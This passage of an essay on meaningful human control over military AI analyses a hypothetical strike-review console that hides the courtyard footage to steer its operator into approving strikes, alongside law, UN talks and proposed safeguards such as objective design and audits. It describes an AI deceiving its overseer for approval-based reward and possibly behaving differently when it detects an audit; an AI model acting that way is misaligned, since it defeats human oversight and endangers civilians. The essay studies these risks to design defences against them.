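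Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person doesn't have substantial control if she presses "fire" because a computer prompts her, without clear awareness of what she is doing.

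The second premise doesn't quite cover the strike-review operator. She reads the reports, thinks about them and knows that a man may die, but she doesn't know why she is seeing these reports and no others. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* is closer to her situation. It describes the common practice of simply keeping an operator "in the kill chain" as too loose a requirement, partly because the way a system presents information can bias the operator.

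Roff and Moyes also list what improves human control over a technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the technology works and where she is using it. Someone must be able to act or intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. The steering console does well on timing, because the reject button works until the last moment. But it does badly on transparency, since the operator can't find out what goal it is pursuing. It also does badly on information, since it hides the courtyard footage. Roff and Moyes don't say how much of each element is enough, and expect governments to settle that politically.

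### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an act if she has guidance control over it. To have guidance control, the process that led to her decision must meet two conditions.

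First, the process must respond to reasons. If she had a strong reason to act differently, it would let her recognise that reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Agoraphobia can fail this condition, because a man who sees someone in danger outside may know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house.

Second, the process must be her own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may blame or praise her for them, and her evidence must support these beliefs. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she can't blame it for the result. Behaviour produced by brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or psychological manipulation can fail this condition even if it responds to reasons.

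Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures that produces a military action. The first condition becomes tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare this to a thermometer. The mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity changes.

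Tracking also applies to facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and use the example of whether children are present at a target. If there were no children, someone relying on the system should not believe that there were, and if there were children, she should believe it. The strike-review console meets only the first condition. The operator won't believe children are present when there are none, but if the courtyard camera shows some, the machine hides the footage and she never finds out.

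The second condition becomes tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may hold her responsible for those effects. Without such a person, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, the system resembles a manipulated human being, whose behaviour responds to somebody's reasons but not to her own. They meant this as an analogy for machines that nobody properly understands, but in the strike-review case the system also includes a person who is actually manipulated.

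### A veto that makes no difference

The argument that steering takes away the operator's control has four steps:

1. She controls whether a strike goes ahead only if the outcome would change when her reasons called for a different decision.
2. A steering machine chooses the display according to its model of her. If she became stricter, it would choose a different display to get the same approval.
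3. As long as the machine can find such a display, the outcome depends on its objective and not on her reasons.
4. She therefore doesn't control the outcome in those cases, although nothing stops her from pressing reject.

Suppose the machine holds two more true reports about the man in the parked car. An analyst's note doubles the odds that he is a combatant, and a neighbour's statement halves them. The two cancel out, so all the evidence still makes him 60 per cent likely to be a combatant. The most incriminating selection the machine can show the operator is the intercepted call and the analyst's note. If she again takes what she sees at face value, she will put the odds that he is a combatant at 12:1, a probability of 92 per cent.

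| Probability she requires | Her decision if she sees everything | What the steering machine shows her | Her decision then |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | Approve | Everything (60%) | Approve |
| More than 80% | Reject | The call (86%) | Approve |
| More than 90% | Reject | The call and the note (92%) | Approve |
| More than 95% | Reject | No selection is enough | Reject |

An operator who sees everything changes her decision if she requires more than 60 per cent certainty, but an operator steered by the machine changes hers only if she requires more than 92 per cent. Between those two figures, the amount of proof the steered operator requires doesn't affect what happens to the man in the car.

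The operator herself still responds to reasons, since she would reject the strike if she saw the footage. This is why she seems to be in control when someone watches her work. But the requirement concerns the strike, and the process that leads to it includes the machine's choice of what she sees. The machine makes that choice to cancel the effect of her good judgment.

### When the machine has no need to steer

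In the first row of the table, the machine shows the operator everything because it predicts that she will approve anyway. This resembles an example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do something and is an excellent judge of what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him decide in favour, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought Jones was as responsible as he would have been if Black had not existed, even though Jones couldn't have done otherwise.

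By the same reasoning, an operator who requires only 50 per cent is responsible for approving the strike. She saw all the evidence and applied her own standard to it. The machine would have hidden the footage from a stricter operator, but that played no part in her decision. Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports this verdict. Under their theory, what would happen in other circumstances matters only as a test of whether the process she actually used responds to reasons, and she doesn't need the power to bring those circumstances about.

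Yet the strike would have gone ahead whether she required 50 per cent or 90. She is responsible for her decision, but she lacks the power over the outcome that her job is supposed to give her. A court deciding whether to blame her should look mainly at what happened that night, but a government deciding whether her review protects anyone also has to consider what would have happened if she had been inclined to refuse.

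Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator reviews 100 doubtful strike proposals, and that with all the evidence she would approve 70 and reject 30. A machine that predicts her perfectly shows her all the evidence for the 70 and hides some of it for the other 30. If this always wins her approval, all 100 strikes go ahead and her review stops none of them. An investigator who examined one of the 70 would still find a well-informed operator making up her own mind.

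David Widerker and Robert Kane both objected that Black, in Frankfurt's example, needs some sign of what Jones is going to decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, then something had already determined it, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have done otherwise.

A real machine would be in the second position, because its predictions are never certain. If it predicted only 24 of the 30 refusals, the operator would still stop the other 6 strikes. She would have some control, but only when the machine failed to predict her refusal, so her control would shrink as its predictions improved.

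### Tracking someone else's reasons

Under the tracking condition, the reasons that count need not be the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow those of designers, lawmakers or commanders, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve a bad purpose. In one of their examples, a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't comply with the laws of war. They consider both conditions met, because the weapon does what he wants and he is clearly to blame. A defender of the steering console could similarly argue that it is under human control, because the commander who ordered it wanted approvals and the console gets them.

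This is plausible if he has examined the evidence about the man in the car, decided to have him killed, and is using the console to get a signature. But he may only have told developers that he wanted more approvals. In that case, he has never heard of this man, and none of his decisions depends on whether there are children in the courtyard. The console carries out his general wish, but he has made no judgment about this strike.

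Roff and Moyes would not accept his general wish as control. They argue that a person must apply legal judgment to each attack, at the level where it takes place, and that orders from higher up are no substitute. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. They admit that the law doesn't define where one attack ends and another begins. This uncertainty matters much more for a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for hours than for a single missile fired at a parked car.

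The objection is stronger when the machine applies the law. The machine that hid the intercepted call from a grieving operator did so only because the evidence fell short of the legal standard. If it works properly, its refusals depend on the evidence in the way lawmakers intended, so the outcome tracks the lawmakers' reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add, however, that a system must respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". So someone must be able to check the machine's refusals, and the operator can't while it is deceiving her. Even if lawyers checked them instead, the lawmakers and lawyers would have control. It would be misleading to tell the public that the operator's own judgment decides who lives.

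### Staff officers and summaries

Commanders have always relied on other people to choose what they read. A staff officer might reduce forty reports to one page, and after a few months he knows which summaries lead to which orders. If selecting information for a commander took away her control, hardly any senior commander would ever have been in control.

Selecting what a commander sees doesn't by itself take away her control. A good summary changes when the evidence does, and it leaves her free to apply her own standard. If she becomes more cautious about civilians, the officer writing the summary may add more detail about them, and she will approve fewer strikes. An officer who responds to her caution by leaving the civilians out takes away her control in the same way as the steering machine. The comparison doesn't excuse the machine, but it shows that people could undermine a commander's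 control long before computers did.

Roff and Moyes note that people's confidence in information depends partly on how reliable its source has been and whether they can verify it. A commander can check the officer's summary against a colleague's, but the strike-review operator has only the console.

### A small push in a close case

Most influence is weaker than in these examples. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a system can respond more or less closely to the reasons of the people who control it. Suppose the strike-review machine can only reorder the reports, and that doing so raises the operator's estimate from 60 to at most 65 per cent. It can then change an operator's decision only if she requires an estimate between those figures, so an operator who requires 80 per cent keeps her control.

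This is a good reason not to say that all steering destroys control, but a small influence can still matter a great deal when a decision is close. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons often fail to settle a choice. He uses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers wouldn't settle the choice. Kozlovski argues that the theory of tracking has neglected such cases, in which a system can't follow the balance of reasons because it favours neither option.

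Some strikes may be like this. An attack might protect a convoy but destroy the only bridge to a hospital, and two conscientious operators might decide differently without either making a mistake. A slight push from the machine could then settle the decision, and later reviewers would find nothing wrong with it. If operators would approve half of 200 such proposals on their own, a machine that raised the approval rate to 80 per cent would produce 60 extra strikes, each of which could be defended.

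The operators may lose something important even though either decision was acceptable. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one option and so help to make herself who she is. If Chang is right, these decisions belong to the operator more fully than any others. The 60 extra strikes also matter to the people near the bridges, whatever they mean for the operator.

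### Human control without the operator

Perhaps the operator's control matters less than its purpose. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic has argued that what makes human control meaningful depends on what the control is for. If it is meant to prevent mistakes, better testing might do more than a tired person at a console. If it is meant to ensure that someone answers for a death, a commander could accept that responsibility in advance.

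Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people deliberate in advance about systems they can't supervise in real time, as patients do when they write instructions for medical care in case they later can't decide. Some systems act too fast for people to follow, such as software that responds to cyberattacks. Others act so slowly that nobody could stay alert, such as an unmanned vessel crossing an ocean. Officers would work with a system in exercises and simulations, slowing it down or speeding it up until they could follow each decision. They would then sign an "advance control directive" stating what it may do.

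A directive could replace some of the strike-review operator's work. Officers could decide in advance, with legal advice, that no strike may go ahead if confidence based on all the evidence is below 80 per cent, and the machine could enforce this. If the rule worked, steering the operator would cause fewer wrongful deaths, because the machine would block strikes below the threshold even if she had been steered into approving them.

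But a directive can set only the standards that officers think of beforehand. Devitt leaves open what the legal limits would be and whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such an agreement. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a patient who signs a directive accepts risks to her own body, while the officers would be accepting risks to other people's. Those people have a stronger claim than the patient does to have someone consider their case at the time of the decision.

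The directive also doesn't justify steering. If the officers' earlier judgment is enough, the armed forces can say so openly and remove the operator from the decision. If they keep her because they want a second judgment that night, a machine that steers her into approving defeats that purpose.

### Who answers for the strike

When the machine succeeds in steering the operator, several people may share the responsibility. Kozlovski distinguishes three senses of responsibility. A person is accountable if others may fairly blame or punish her, and answerable if she is the one who can explain and justify what she did. An act is attributable to her if it expresses her own values.

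He illustrates them with the example of Herbert, who runs a company's hiring and uses software to recommend candidates. The software is biased against black women, but it is officially accredited and doesn't show its reasons, so Herbert reasonably trusts it. When he rejects a woman named April on its advice, he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he couldn't have known about it. He also can't explain why the software rejected her, and the decision doesn't show that he is a racist.

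Unlike Herbert, the strike-review operator has reasons of her own. She can explain that the call made the man 86 per cent likely to be a combatant and that she requires 80. Her approval also expresses her values, since it shows that she will authorise a killing on evidence of that strength. But she can't explain why she didn't see the footage, and she doesn't deserve blame for missing something she had no way to find. The same is true of Renzo's Bianca, who acted on planted evidence. Bianca can be responsible for her choice, as Renzo holds, and still be much less to blame than someone who knew the truth.

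Fischer and Ravizza's second condition is that a decision be the person's own, and they list manipulation among the things that can prevent this. Their examples, such as brainwashing, change how someone thinks, whereas the machine changes only what the operator thinks about. The decision was therefore hers if only her own mind counts as part of the process that produced it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose including the console in that process. On their view the decision was not hers, because she never accepted a rule for selecting evidence that she didn't know existed.

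An operator may also be responsible because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. If a friend had secretly drugged his tea instead, the friend would be responsible. An operator who learned in training that developers scored the console on the approvals it received, and did nothing about it, would share the blame for what followed, like the driver who chose to drink.

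Van den Hoven argues that pilots must check before takeoff whether their aircraft will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't override a collision-avoidance system may be responsible for a resulting crash. But she also depends on engineers and inspectors whose work she can't repeat, so the designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Similarly, an operator can't check how a console selects the evidence it shows her unless its designers have given her a way to do so.

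Tracing can also fail completely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who understand a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands the system and feels answerable for it. The strike-review console could produce the same gap. Its developers may know that they reward approvals but think the final decision is the operator's problem, while she takes the decision seriously and believes the console shows her what matters. The gap is wider if the machine learned during training to hide footage and nobody noticed.

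The person who pressed the button is the easiest to identify. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match both her ability and her authority to control a system. The operator has full authority over the strike, but she has little ability to decide otherwise while the machine is manipulating her. Holding her fully responsible would be unfair and would also give the developers and the commander less reason to fix the console.

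The law might hold the commander responsible, though not easily. Roff and Moyes explain that a commander is responsible for failing to prevent his subordinates' crimes only if he had effective control over them. They recommend treating autonomous weapons as tools, so that existing rules apply to the people who use them. For the near term, Roff has separately compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or care for an animal properly may be guilty of dereliction of duty even if he didn't intend the harm it caused. A commander who puts an adaptive console into service without finding out what it has learned to do could similarly be at fault.

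### Acting on a thought before it becomes a decision

An operator at a console can imagine approving a strike without approving it, because she has to move her hand before anything happens. A brain-computer interface could remove that step, and the system might then act before she has made up her mind.

Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, examines this possibility with a civilian example. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, was the first person to receive a brain implant from Neuralink, and in 2024 he used it to play chess on a computer. To move a pawn, he forms an intention and then imagines the movement. The implant detects the brain activity that goes with imagining, and software turns it into a movement on the screen.

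Arbaugh might also picture his pawn on one square, then on another, without having chosen between them. Imagining a possible move activates many of the same brain areas as imagining one he intends to make, so the interface might play a move he hasn't chosen. Mehta calls this the contemplation conundrum. The move would be voluntary, because he wanted to play and deliberately pictured the board, but not intentional, because he never chose it.

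Designers could make the interface respond only to the strongest signals, assuming that people imagine a move more vividly when they intend to make it. Mehta doubts this would solve the problem. Vividness varies widely between people, and no study has found a brain signal that reliably separates picturing an action from deciding on it. Even the readiness potential, electrical activity that builds up before a movement, can look the same when someone merely imagines moving. The conundrum is a philosophical argument based on these findings, and nobody has measured how often such errors would happen.

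Suppose a weapon fires as soon as its interface detects a strong signal for "approve" from the operator. With invented figures, say the interface detects this signal in 95 per cent of the cases she would go on to approve, and in 20 per cent of the cases she would go on to reject, because she pictures approving them while she thinks. If she would approve half of all proposals, the system carries out strikes she would have approved in 47.5 per cent of cases and strikes she would have rejected in 10 per cent. About one strike in six would be one that she was only considering and would have rejected.

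The interface acts without waiting for the operator's decision, whereas a steering machine influences her decision and then waits for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. The interface would fail in a similar way, by tracking what she imagines instead of what she decides. This might even affect a careful operator more, since she pictures more possibilities before deciding.

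*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) considers such interfaces for fighter pilots. Several air forces are developing "loyal wingmen", armed drones that would fly beside a crewed jet, with perhaps five drones to each pilot. The pilot would direct the drones without flying them, and their software could present targets faster than she could check them. An interface might help her keep up, because brain signals are typically faster than body movements. For example, she might be able to stop a drone from firing at an airliner that its software had mistaken for a threat.

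Enemark thinks the risks outweigh this benefit. The interface would also send information from the drones' software directly into the pilot's brain, and she might come to feel that she and the software were thinking as one. If so, she could still say no, but she would have lost her separate point of view, and the idea of overriding the software might no longer make sense to her.

He presents the scenario as hypothetical, and no experiment shows that pilots would feel this way. By contrast, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested that brain-computer interfaces could become the only way for people to stay involved in decisions made at machine speed. Both predictions may be right, since a pilot could be closely involved in every decision without contributing anything of her own.

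An interface that sends signals into the brain would also make it easier to decide whether the operator's decision was her own. When a machine hides footage, the operator still reasons normally, so people can argue about whether she owns the decision. Changing her brain activity to make her feel certain would be much closer to the direct manipulation that Fischer and Ravizza treat as an excuse. The epilepsy implants that Munyon describes can alter brain activity, but that doesn't show that such a device could produce a belief about a target.

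Enemark raises another danger, this time to the pilot. The laws of war protect captured soldiers because they are no longer a threat. A captured pilot with an implant might still call in a drone strike from her cell. Her captors might kill her or remove the implant by force, and they might do the same to other pilots they merely suspect of having one.

The designers of such an interface could require the pilot to confirm a strike separately, such as by pressing a switch, before a weapon fires. This would restore the moment between considering a strike and ordering it, but it would lose some of the speed that was the reason for connecting her brain to the weapon.

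## Which rules and designs could protect the operator's judgment?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) prohibits manipulation in terms that fit the strike-review case closely, but it exempts military systems. The prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. It covers selling an AI system, putting it into service and using it. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to establish four things:

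- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, she takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

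A console that hides the courtyard footage to get approvals would probably meet all four conditions. It deceives the operator about the evidence, she approves a strike she would otherwise have refused, and the man in the car dies. The harm counts even though it falls on him rather than on her.

The word "purposefully" would make the Act harder to apply if the console had learned to hide footage without anyone wanting it to. Under recital 29 of the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. But a company could still argue that manipulation was nobody's purpose, and a court would then have to decide whether a machine's objective counts as one. The words "materially" and "appreciably" also allow small influences, so the Act might not cover reordering the reports, even if the new order settles a close case.

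Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. If a police force bought the same console to review armed raids, the ban would normally apply to that use. One reason given in the preamble for the exclusion is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI and lethal force.

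### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Pentagon policy covers weapons that wait for a human decision. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ..." The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept this wording. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

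A developer could argue that the steering console complies because the operator reads the reports and makes a judgment. A critic could answer that she can't judge footage she doesn't know exists. The directive doesn't settle this, since it doesn't define "appropriate", and the United States told the UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation. The directive also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and the steering console could easily meet that requirement because everything on its screen is clear.

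Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt. A weapon that finds and prioritises targets counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over selecting them. A lawyer could argue that an operator steered by the machine has lost that control, so the weapon needs the senior review. This would be a new interpretation of the rule, and it wouldn't help if the Pentagon classified the console as separate decision-support software.

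### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) did much of the work. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The strike-review system seems to fall outside this description, because no strike happens until the operator approves.

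Even if it were covered, the draft's safeguards would do little for her. Under the draft, states should train operators, reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces, but none of these measures would show her the hidden footage.

A draft from July 2026 contained a more useful requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that the draft's paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how autonomous weapons operate. The committee wanted to keep this paragraph. Traceability might have given an investigator grounds to ask how the software chose what to show the operator, although the paragraph was about the weapon's functions, not the evidence the operator saw.

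On 3 September the chair introduced a softer version. He explained that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that "it can be understood", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A developer's understanding might satisfy this wording even if the operator had none.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, but it leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and the earlier references to design and development. Leaving out design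 and development matters for steering because that is when developers choose the machine's objective.

The final definition could still cover some systems that wait for an operator. In another automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair stresses that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A system that normally waits for approval but could fire without it might therefore count as an autonomous weapon. In that case, a critic could argue that steering the operator removes the human judgment that the text requires.

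States would probably disagree about that too. Türkiye said for the record that the references to human judgment create no new legal standard. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on the same subject and that the text is non-binding. Russia said at a preparatory meeting a week later that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

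The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an international instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The convention requires consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

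The new mandate concerns autonomous weapons, so it may never cover a console whose operator approves each strike. The ICRC's stronger proposals might not cover it either. The organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would stop a machine from attacking the man in the car by itself, but not from steering someone into approving the attack. To cover the console clearly, states would need a rule about any software that selects evidence for a person who authorises force.

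An older rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, might help in the meantime. It requires parties to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. A reviewer could treat the console as part of a method of warfare and ask how it selects evidence. But states conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, and neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to the Protocol.

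Armed forces can also set requirements when they buy equipment. In a briefing at the 2026 talks, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the stage when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer could require several protections in the machine's design.

### Taking approval out of the objective

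A buyer could forbid developers from rewarding the machine for approvals. The informing formula already leaves approvals out. In the investment game that Dezfouli and colleagues designed, only the adversary with a selfish objective exploited the players. This gives some reason to think that changing the objective matters.

However, a machine can still be rewarded for approvals through another measure. In an invented example, approving a strike takes 40 seconds and rejecting one takes 100, because a rejection needs a written reason. If operators approve half of all proposals, the average review takes 70 seconds. If they approve 80 per cent, it takes 52. A machine scored only on review speed would therefore do better when operators approved more, even though its developers never set approval as a goal. Scoring a machine on operators' ratings can cause similar trouble, as Williams and colleagues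 showed with models trained on simulated users' feedback.

Excluding approvals can also make a display slower to evaluate, because developers often learn whether a display works by watching what people do with it. If they can't use operators' decisions, they may have to test how well operators understand the evidence instead.

### Removing the incentive to change her

Sometimes developers can't keep the operator's decision out of the objective, because the outcome they care about depends on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to avoid rewarding a machine for influencing a person. Developers draw a diagram of how the machine's actions lead to its reward and mark as "delicate" any parts of the world that the machine shouldn't use as a means, such as a person's preferences. Training then counts only the effects on reward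 that don't pass through those parts.

In an invented example, a machine earns 10 points for each approval and loses a point for each minute of reading. Its developers mark the operator's decision as delicate and score every display as if operators approved 55 per cent of proposals, which is the approval rate when reports appear in order of arrival.

| Display | Approval rate | Reading time | Ordinary score | Score with approvals fixed at 55% |
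|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in order of arrival | 55% | 4 minutes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clear summary of both reports | 20% | 2 minutes | 0 | 3.5 |
| Intercepted call only | 90% | 1 minute | 8 | 4.5 |

Removing the machine's incentive to influence the operator's decision isn't enough to ensure that it informs her. With the ordinary score, the machine hides the footage because this gets approvals. With approvals fixed, it has no reason to influence her decision, but it still hides the footage because a shorter display saves time. It chooses the clear summary only if the developers also require it to show every important report.

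The developers must also choose carefully what to protect. If they mark the operator's belief about the target as delicate, the machine gains nothing by correcting a mistaken belief. They could instead protect her trust in the machine and the amount of proof she requires, and reward the accuracy of her belief separately. But the method depends on an accurate diagram. If the diagram omits the fact that late proposals reach her when she is tired, for example, the machine can still benefit from her tiredness.

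Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) later tried another training method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They predicted how a recommendation system would change its users' preferences and penalised the changes they considered unsafe. They tested the method on simulated users.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained machines to consider only the immediate reward for each step, while an overseer judged whether the step looked sensible for the longer term. This prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating by language models and by simulated agents in simple grid worlds. The method could discourage a machine from building the operator's trust through weeks of honest advice in order to exploit that trust later. It would do less to prevent a single misleading display, especially if the overseer also saw only what the machine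 selected. It could also make the machine less useful, because the machine wouldn't learn good long-term plans that the overseer failed to recognise.

Guo and colleagues used simulations to test a bonus for accurate recommendations, which has a similar purpose. None of these tests involved a trained operator reviewing strikes.

### Showing the operator her own model

A console could show the operator what it has recorded about her, for example that she approves more often when an intercepted call comes first. She could correct mistakes in the record and learn where to be careful. The buttons in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did part of this. They showed pilots the software's estimate of what they were doing, but not how a display might influence them.

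People can know about an influence and still be swayed by it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical end-of-life care directive with some options already selected. The preselected options still influenced people who had learned about them.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. This may be partly because disclosure made the advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, which wouldn't apply to a machine. But a machine that continued to train on approvals could learn to exaggerate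 because stronger displays would cancel out the operator's caution.

The record of the operator's weaknesses also needs protection. An intruder who obtained it would know how to exploit them, and a commander might use it to choose the operator most likely to approve.

### Evidence from somewhere else

The operator would be harder to manipulate if she could open the courtyard camera's recordings without going through the machine. This works only if the other source is independent of the machine, unlike a second operator who uses the same console.

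Checking everything independently would bring back the overload that the machine was supposed to reduce. Random checks would take less work. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine hides important evidence in 30 of 100 proposals, and a second reviewer examines the original recordings for 10 proposals chosen at random. There is a 98 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 30. If the machine hides evidence in only 3 proposals, the chance falls to 27 per cent. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing a pattern of hidden evidence than at preventing a particular wrongful strike. A check can help the man in the car only if it happens before the strike.

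### Auditing the machine without banning the model

A simpler rule would forbid operator models. It would prevent steering based on an individual's habits, but a console could still exploit the habits of operators in general. The rule would also remove benefits, such as the explanations that Li and Yin selected to improve people's accuracy. Without a model, a console couldn't reduce mistakes caused by overload by waiting for a quiet moment or shortening a summary when an operator was close to her limit.

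An audit could instead check how the machine uses its model of the operator. The auditor reruns past proposals with the same underlying evidence but with several operator models that differ in only one respect. An operator's reading speed can reasonably affect the length or layout of a display, but the amount of proof she requires should not affect which evidence she sees.

The auditor also needs a way to compare displays. One option is to calculate the probability that a fixed, imaginary reader would reach after seeing each display. In the example with four reports, the audit would produce these results for three machines:

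| Proof the operator requires | Informing machine | Machine that steers each operator | Machine that shows everyone only the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| More than 80% | 60% | 86% | 86% |
| More than 90% | 60% | 92% | 86% |

The auditor can identify the machine that steers each operator because its figures change. The last machine's figures don't change, but they are 26 points too high, so the auditor must also compare every display with the full evidence. As a further check, the auditor could change the facts while keeping the operator model fixed.

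Researchers have used the same principle to detect discrimination. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. Those with white-sounding names received about 50 per cent more replies. An auditor wouldn't need to decide whether a machine has intentions, just as the researchers didn't need to know what any employer was thinking. For strike consoles, however, the audit is still only a proposal.

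The audit also avoids a likely objection from governments and manufacturers, because the auditor doesn't need source code or training data. Türkiye insisted in September that the UN text shouldn't require anyone to share either. The auditor does need permission to change the operator model and record every display.

A language model may have no separate operator model to change. The auditor would then have to substitute the record of another operator's conversations, which would make it harder to change one characteristic at a time. The imaginary reader also can't detect an influence that depends on the order of reports, because it reaches the same probability whichever comes first. The auditor would have to test that on people. The imaginary reader also wouldn't detect alerts that return until the operator approves, or doubtful proposals that arrive only when she is tired, unless the auditor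 also recorded timing and repetition.

A machine might also behave differently if it could tell the audit from real work. Auditors could reduce this risk by mixing test proposals into an ordinary training exercise. If the machine keeps learning from operators after it enters service, auditors would have to repeat the audit, because the machine could begin to steer people after passing.
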